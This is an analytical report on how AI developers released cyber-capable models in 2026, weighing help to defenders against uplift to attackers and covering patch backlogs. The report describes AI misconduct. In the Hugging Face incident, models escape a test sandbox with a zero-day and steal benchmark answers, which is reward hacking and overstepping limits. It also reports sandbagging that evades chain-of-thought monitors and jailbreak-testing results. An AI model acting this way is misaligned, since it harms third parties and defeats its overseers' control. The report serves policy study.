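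In a footnote to the card, Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. It had concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required, which shows that a company can act on cyber risk without a binding threshold. But a company can also lift a voluntary restriction whenever it chooses, and the policy included no cyber test that outsiders could use to judge when a general release would be safe.

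In *Claude Mythos* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz supported withholding Mythos because releasing it would let "anyone with a credit card" find zero-days in nearly all software. He contrasted this specific danger with OpenAI's general precaution in 2019, when it delayed the release of an early language model, GPT-2, without knowing what harm it might do.

*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a reader's commentary, suggests that Anthropic was weighing net risk, much as in the Model Z example, and wanted defenders to have a head start before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's own account of its release decision is narrower and doesn't estimate how much harm the head start would prevent, so the decision can't be used to test a forecast of that benefit.

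### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a similarly capable model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is not capable enough to complete the most dangerous tasks. It also diverts certain requests that could help someone copy the model's abilities.

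Separate AI systems called classifiers decide which requests to divert. Anthropic expected determined attempts to get past them, because criminals could make money from abilities like Mythos's. It concluded that the safeguards needed to be hard to bypass and cover a broad range of requests.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic described the model's safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". More than 1,000 hours of testing hadn't produced a universal jailbreak. This looks much better than OpenAI's result, in which testers found six complete jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, but the two companies used different testers and requests, so the results aren't directly comparable.

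Fable 5's safeguards withheld much of its cyber ability from ordinary defenders as well as attackers, so defender benefit can't have been the main reason for releasing it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the model as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks. The public could still use it for research, office work and other programming. Separating these uses from the dangerous ones let Anthropic release the model without claiming that defenders would gain more than attackers.

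The classifiers diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average covers all users, most of whom rarely ask about hacking. A malware analyst would probably trigger them much more often, so the figure doesn't measure how much useful defensive work the classifiers prevented.

Anthropic removed some of the safeguards from Mythos 5 and worked with the US government to provide it to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave them access because of the benefit to defenders. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, so approved defenders could search more software for the same money.

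### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol by July and rated it High. It added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse, and it improved protection against universal jailbreaks. The rating was soon disputed because of what the model did during a test.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a locked-down test environment at OpenAI. They used a zero-day to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reported in Fortune that month that several experts thought the models had already reached the Critical level.

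Calvin thought at least the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that it did on a plain reading of the framework, but noted that the framework refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this incident didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

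OpenAI didn't answer the question about the rating at the time. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers and a technical report. In August, it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. In September, it added that, according to later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

That reply supports the claim that the public version was safer than the tested version, but it doesn't settle the critics' question. If the tested models met the definition of Critical, safeguards on the public version could reduce the risk of releasing them but could not change their rating.

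The incident also revived the February dispute about autonomy. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so Johnston asked where the extra safeguards were now. Neither the critics nor OpenAI treated help to defenders as relevant to the rating.

### The August warning about GPT-6 Astra

On August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It issued its warning about the model the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

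Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face incident, but the incident had led OpenAI to pause some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems. On August 18, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, was still on hold. Many other uses of Astra in research also remained paused. The required monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

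Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI ended its August 7 announcement by saying that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It did not use the available argument that every week of delay left defenders exposed as a reason to continue the paused work.

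Whether the pause went far enough depends on how one reads the framework's instruction to "halt further development" of a Critical model. OpenAI stopped work that did not meet its new security rules and let other work continue. It restarted the largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on August 28, four days before publicly rating Astra Critical.

A strict reader could object that a halt should cover all development. OpenAI could reply that in early August it only suspected Critical capability, and that it restarted the run after putting new requirements in place. The framework supports this reply because it allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But OpenAI both wrote the new requirements and decided that its work met them.

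### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Astra might have learned about some of these flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. In that test, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to attack a browser and an operating system, without giving it ideas or guidance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

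Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical threshold refers to hardened systems, OpenAI could have used this result to justify a lower rating, but it chose the higher one based on its own tests.

Astra also wrote patches for the flaws it found in the expert tests, and OpenAI sent the findings to the software's maintainers. This helped defenders, but OpenAI did not use it to argue that Astra fell below the threshold.

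### The case that Astra's safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra causing harm on its own. In OpenAI's best-known result on misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attempts that succeeded fell by almost four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

The older model's score was likely to be low because the test used requests that attacker models had designed to beat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI took half the requests from an attacker model that it hadn't used in Astra's training, to check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks.

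A refusal rate for single requests can also overstate a model's safety against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the 36% is only illustrative. However, the test covered Astra without the additional filters that users of the public version also have to get past.

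Four private companies and OpenAI tested Astra together with its filters. The companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The search had access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, which made jailbreaks easier to find than they would be for an outsider.

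OpenAI tested whether Astra would cause harm on its own by giving it very difficult hacking puzzles and planting an answer in the surrounding computer system, where the model wasn't supposed to look. This resembled the situation that led to the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, attacked the surrounding system in about 55% of cases, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would behave reliably elsewhere.

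Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding its intentions. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly every time for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admitted that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly trying to underperform.

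The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would use them. In its summary on release day, OpenAI replied that the findings about evasion came largely from tests where the model was instructed to evade the monitors, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Even so, monitoring was one of the safeguards meant to catch Astra if its training failed, and on this measure monitoring had become weaker as the model became more dangerous.

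OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation after seeing a confidential report, and the company's leaders made the final decision. OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of the remaining risk or a maximum it would have accepted, so outsiders can judge the quality of the tests but can't calculate how close the risk came to being unacceptable.

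### What part defender benefit played in the Astra release

The system card describes three disasters that OpenAI considered in its cyber assessment: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each, OpenAI assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needed. As publicly described, the assessment doesn't subtract attacks that defenders would prevent.

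OpenAI called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach", but it cited its work on safeguards as its reason for believing Astra was ready for release. That reasoning would support the release equally well if Astra were useful for other work but could not help defenders at all.

The developer has not said it counted defender benefit against attacker uplift when it decided to release the model, and the public evidence doesn't show that it did. The confidential report may contain more.

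The benefit to defenders influenced who got access. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also compared how often Astra completed defensive tasks with and without Daybreak Blue approval.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to confirm a flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
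| Simulated attacks on a defender's own systems | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tests of finding, analysing and patching flaws. But it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, most of which went beyond what Blue was meant to allow.

The low figures for standard access show how much defensive work OpenAI was willing to block. It acknowledged that the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt honest work, including work unrelated to security. This suggests that OpenAI wasn't using defender benefit as an excuse for loose safeguards. But the pattern alone doesn't reveal how OpenAI reasoned, because a company that calculated net risk might also choose strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted defenders.

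OpenAI plans to permit more advanced defensive work as its safeguards become more precise and its checks on users become stronger. If it loosens its restrictions because these improvements keep misuse equally low, the benefit to defenders will still affect only access. If it does so because it expects defenders to gain more than attackers, it will be accepting extra risk in return for that benefit, even though Astra is already on the market and its rating hasn't changed.

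### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic repeated its June arrangement on November 9. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Defender benefit was again a reason to give certain users more access, while the public release relied on safeguards.

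By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had arrived at similar arrangements from different starting points, with each company deciding for itself whether its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's framework required it to find safeguards sufficient before releasing a model rated Critical. Anthropic first withheld Mythos Preview at its own discretion, then released a public version once it considered its safeguards robust enough.

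## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers, and as quickly

A developer that bases release decisions on net risk has to show that defenders gain more than attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic justified their 2026 releases without showing this. Whether defenders gain more depends on how many flaws they fix before attackers exploit them, how much easier attacks become, and how long only defenders have the better tools.

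### From a found flaw to an installed patch

After a model finds a flaw, someone has to confirm it is real, report it, write a patch and install it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for most of these stages for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Six outside security firms review the models' findings and write reports on the real ones, starting with the most serious. The table gives the totals as of November 2, 2026.

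| Stage | Flaws | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by a model | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by people | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |
| Patch installed by users | Not published | Not published |

Not every report went through every stage. Only 1,862 came through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without the same check, so some of those may describe flaws that don't exist.

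Most candidate vulnerabilities are still waiting for someone to review them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in early October that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates in six months. At that pace, reviewing the 31,590 that remained in November would take over two and a half years, even if the models found no more. But the models had found almost 9,000 more in under four weeks.

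Maintainers then take time to patch the flaws that do reach them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next five months, it reported about 21 flaws a day while maintainers patched about three. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reported flaws tripled from about 1,500 to 4,458.

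That backlog overstates the problem somewhat. Many reports are recent, and the convention is to give maintainers 90 days before publishing details. Maintainers may also decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing, and they sometimes fix others without announcing it. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But that average can only include flaws that have been patched, and by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

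Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard that helps explain this. In 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

### Disputes about the counts

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports far fewer patches than Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found 217 fixes in the detailed ledger behind the dashboard, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629.

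The ledger hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck found 442 flaws in the public catalogue that it could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those added in 2026. That is about twice the 217 fixes in the ledger, so 217 is probably too low. But even if 629 is the correct number of fixes, seven out of eight reported flaws have no patch.

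The models also overrate how serious the flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The dashboard's 94% confirmation rate also needs care, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

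Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service meant to get around the shortage of reviewers by sending findings, without human review, straight to projects that ask for them. The maintainers then have to check the findings themselves. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had published, accepted six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to judge nine. One project can't establish a general rate, but a maintainer who has to read four reports to find one minor flaw has less time to write patches.

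### Companies that fix their own code

Project Glasswing's partners have found far more flaws than Anthropic's open-source scanning. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners between April and July. The open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical severity. Only some partners answered the survey behind the partner count, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

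Anthropic does not have a complete count of patches. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Those that did may be the ones with the best results.

Still, companies probably patch their own code faster than volunteers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using a public model less capable than Mythos Preview. By the end of those weeks, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer.

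OpenAI's numbers are larger but harder to interpret. Between March and June, its Codex Security product scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automated check classified over 500,000 as fixed. A finding may not be a real flaw, and OpenAI doesn't state how often the automated check is wrong, so the 70,000 figure is better evidence.

OpenAI pays for security engineers as well as scans for open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which these engineers check findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. A first five-day effort turned up hundreds of issues for review, and maintainers merged dozens of patches. The model still reported more issues than people could fix in that time, but maintainers didn't have to do all the checking themselves.

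Models can write patches too, though someone still has to review them. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

### Installation

Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, though Anthropic warns there that users may not have widely installed it. How long installation takes depends on the software. A company such as Cloudflare runs the programs it writes, so it can install its own fix. Most Windows computers in Microsoft's automated service get a patch within seven days. But when the flaw is in a shared library, every manufacturer that uses it has to build a new version of its product, which every customer then has to install.

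Mythos Preview found one such flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to run a fake banking website that looked entirely legitimate. The maintainers have fixed the library, but Anthropic gives no figure for how many devices have the fix.

### Why flaws found are not harm averted

A patch averts harm only if attackers would have used the flaw, the intended victim installs the patch in time, and the attackers don't use another flaw instead. Most flaws fail the first condition. Todd reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws (1.3%) by mid-2026, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. At that rate, attackers would have used about eight of the 629 patched open-source flaws. If half the intended victims had installed the patches, the effect would be like blocking about four flaws completely.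 This calculation is crude, because the 1.3% covers flaws that were already public and misses unnoticed attacks. But it explains why a total of 129,000 flaws could correspond to a large reduction in harm or a fairly small one.

Counting patches can also understate the value of a single well-timed one. In May 2026, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5. Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers break into fully updated software, began two days later. Contestants withdrew five of the six Firefox entries after the patch, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

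If the patch stopped them, several skilled teams had independently found the same flaw as the AI-assisted defenders. That rate of rediscovery would be much higher than in the older studies of secret exploits, where outsiders found about 6% of flaws in a year. Six contest entries are a tiny sample, and the teams may have had other reasons to withdraw. But many experts search Firefox for flaws, and it seems likely that defenders there are finding some that attackers would have used.

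Anthropic's ledger may contain more evidence of rediscovery. It listed two duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November, when they made up nearly a quarter of its entries. VulnCheck argues that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice, which would not be evidence about attackers. Anthropic could settle this by listing the two kinds separately.

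Defenders also get benefits that a count of flaws leaves out, such as stopping fraud without having to patch anything. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### What attackers have gained

So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442. One was in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program. This is some evidence against Rescorla's expectation that a wave of attacks would follow each report. However, attackers may take months to use a flaw, and Anthropic has not yet published the details of most of the flaws it has reported.

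VulnCheck concludes that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated. Its data don't fully support that, because attackers with a powerful model don't need the flaws defenders have published. They can search for their own or build exploits from other vendors' patches. A better test would be how many attacks succeed with AI help. There are three kinds of evidence on this.

Documented attacks prove that criminals and states use AI, but they don't show how much total harm has changed. The clearest cases are the Chinese spying campaign of 2025 and the extortion of 17 organisations. Investigators learned of both because the attackers used a model whose developer could monitor them. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave the developer no records, so published cases probably understate how often attackers use AI.

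Laboratory results measure what a model could do for an attacker. Mythos Preview wrote Windows exploits for about $2,000 each and was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. In June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for verified defenders. The updated model turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of cases on one test, up from 26% for ordinary GPT-5.5. On a test of reproducing known flaws, its score rose only from 81.8% to 85.6%. The second gain was smaller partly because a score near 100% has little room to rise, but an update meant for defenders clearly improved exploitation as well.

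Attackers get those abilities only if they can get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models block most cyber work. In one test of multi-stage attacks, the safeguards on the public version of Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task at the first request. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Much therefore depends on vetting, because an attacker who obtained a Red Team account would face no obstacle from the safeguards on this test. The test doesn't show how the public version would fare against a determined attacker who rewords the requests.

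The third kind of evidence is inference from the economics of cyberattacks. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers are scarce. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intrusion, even if its defences are weak, because experts have more valuable targets.

Cheaper attacks could make more small companies worth attacking. Suppose an attack on one such company has a 20% chance of bringing in $20,000, so it is worth $4,000 on average. If a custom exploit costs $30,000 in expert time, the attack isn't worth making. If a model cuts that cost to $2,000, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's software is no weaker than before.

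Irregular supports this claim with its own tests of models and gives no figures for actual attacks on small companies. Sanabria found that attackers' use of zero-days had not increased, but this is only weak evidence against the claim, because attackers who want many small victims would probably start with known flaws.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start until attackers can use an equally capable one without effective safeguards. The time until a rival company matches the model and the time until a freely downloadable model does are separate lags, because a rival company usually puts safeguards on its model, while attackers can remove any safeguards on a downloadable one.

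The lag in cyber skill among the leading companies has been short. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, could reproduce 83% of the known flaws in CyberGym, a standard test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 81.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber passed Mythos Preview in June. The gap was wider on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, which Mythos Preview gained control of three times as often as GPT-5.5. OpenAI was therefore level with Anthropic or up to a few months behind, depending on the test.

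There are only rough estimates of when a downloadable model will match Mythos Preview. Ee and Kraprayoon's figure of about eight months describes how long downloadable models have tended to lag across all kinds of ability, and cyber skill may spread faster or slower. Counted from April 2026, that lag would put a downloadable equivalent in December. In June, Anthropic warned that the companies it expected to catch up within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, could release their models without safeguards.

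The table compares these estimates with the time defenders need. The last two rows assume that maintainers and reviewers keep working at their 2026 pace and that no new flaws arrive.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A Windows patch reaches 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices | 7 days |
| Maintainers patch a serious open-source flaw, among those they have patched | 2 weeks on average |
| Usual limit before a finder publishes a flaw | 90 days |
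| Downloadable models catch up | About 8 months |
| Many other companies catch up, as forecast in June | 6 to 12 months |
| Reviewers check the remaining open-source candidates | Over 2.5 years |
| Maintainers patch the flaws already reported to them | 3 to 4 years |

An eight-month head start is plenty for a company that writes its own patches and installs them automatically, but far too short for open-source software at the current pace of patching. If attackers get an equivalent of Mythos Preview in early 2027, they could search the same projects and find many of the same flaws, most of them still unpatched. In June, VulnCheck asked how many of the waiting flaws adversaries would find and exploit before Anthropic got to them.

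Defenders can do better than those last two rows suggest by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. If only about 1% of flaws ever matter to attackers, maintainers don't have to patch all 4,458. But they do have to identify the ones that matter, which is difficult when the model rates nine out of ten as serious.

Newer models also give defenders new head starts. Approved organisations now have access to Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, so an attacker with something like Mythos Preview would still have the weaker tool. But a better tool for finding flaws is little help to maintainers who already receive more reports than they have time to handle.

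### Systems that rarely or never get patches

Some systems won't get the patch however long the head start lasts. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, the owner may not know that the device contains the flawed software, or a hospital may be unable to switch off a machine it needs every day. For these owners, a published patch can make matters worse, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

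Average losses can fall even when owners who never patch lose more. In the Model Z example, attacks rise by half, but the patches cut the success rate from 10% to 4%. Owners who install them therefore lose 40% less, while those who never patch lose 50% more. If three quarters of systems have the patches, total harm still falls.

These owners need protection that works even when the flaw remains. Anthropic recommends measures that the US standards agency NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre already advise, such as more secure default settings, a second login check, and detailed logs that help people notice a break-in. Irregular suggests borrowing from the design of safety-critical systems, so that an intruder who gets into one machine can't reach the rest, and a computer failure doesn't stop a pump or a ventilator from working safely.

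AI can also help with this, for example by watching for dangerous changes in a network's settings. But to count the benefit, a developer would need to know how many owners of old systems have taken such measures. The number of flaws its model found would be irrelevant for these owners.

### Where experts disagree

Irregular thinks AI helps attackers more in the circumstances most organisations face, because an attacker can choose the weakest point while a defender has to protect everything. Defenders also have to spend time investigating every alert that attackers set off. Saxe expects AI to help defenders more, partly because they control the software under attack. Each may be right about different defenders. Saxe's description fits Mozilla or Microsoft well, while Irregular's fits a water utility that buys its software and has one person to look after it.

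In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, points out that almost none of the flaws it found had patches, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If other models were just as good, restricting Mythos gave defenders hardly any head start.

Results from the AI Security Institute and the security company XBOW suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead at carrying out whole attacks. XBOW called it a significant step up at exploiting websites. Neither set of results settles whether it was ahead at finding flaws. Schneier's complaint about missing details still applies to the partners' 129,000 flaws, which outsiders can't check.

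The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Todd that finding flaws was never the real bottleneck. In this view, defenders gain most from knowing which flaws matter and from stopping intruders who get in anyway. A model that finds ten times as many flaws doesn't necessarily help with either.

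Some of the disagreement is about timing. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make software much safer eventually, but warns of new risks in the period when people find flaws quickly but still patch them slowly. In the long run, developers can use a model to catch flaws before they release a program, which avoids the slowest stage, installing patches. They can also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors.

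The evidence for an interim problem is strong for open-source software, where the backlog of reported flaws tripled in five months. The evidence for the long-run gain is mostly theoretical. It would be stronger if repeated scans of the same program found progressively fewer new flaws, because defenders would then be removing flaws faster than programmers add them. Mozilla's 271 fixes don't show that this is happening, because a more capable model had found more than ten times as many flaws as the one before it.

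Even if defenders gain in the long run, the gain comes too late for people who lose money or medical care to attacks in the meantime. A developer also can't credit one release with the whole gain, because if rivals are a few months behind, most of it would happen anyway, only slightly later.

### What anyone has measured

The net-risk formula needs the number of attacks, their success rate and the loss per successful attack, each with and without the release. The table sorts these inputs by how well anyone knows them.

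| Input | Best available evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found and confirmed | Anthropic's dashboard, partner survey | Measured, though maintainers often disagree about severity |
| Patches written | 629 on the dashboard, 217 in the ledger | Measured for open source, with conflicting totals, and incomplete for partners |
| Patch coverage | Seven days to 90% of enrolled Windows devices | Measured for a few products, otherwise unpublished |
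| Flaws attackers would otherwise have used | 1.3% of AI-found flaws exploited | Guessed from known attacks |
| Extra attack attempts because of a model | Individual cases that developers disclosed | Guessed |
| Success rate against real, defended systems | Simulated networks, mostly without defenders | Guessed from laboratory tests |
| Loss per successful attack | Anterola and colleagues' harm model | Mostly guessed |
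| Length of the head start | Test scores, past lags, Anthropic's forecast | Measured among rivals on some tests, guessed for downloadable models |
| Harm averted by one company's release | None | Unpublished |

The result depends more on the guessed inputs than on the measured ones. The number of flaws found isn't in the formula and affects the result only through patch coverage and the share of flaws that attackers would have used. If a developer is wrong about that share by a factor of five, its estimate of the harm that patches avert is wrong by the same factor, however carefully it counted the flaws.

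Patch coverage is probably the easiest gap to fill. Anthropic already surveys its partners about the flaws they find, and many of them can see which version of their software each customer runs. Anthropic could ask them what share of customers have installed each serious patch after 30 and 90 days, and publish the totals without naming any company. Extra attack attempts are much harder to measure, because the attackers who matter most for that number use models that nobody monitors.
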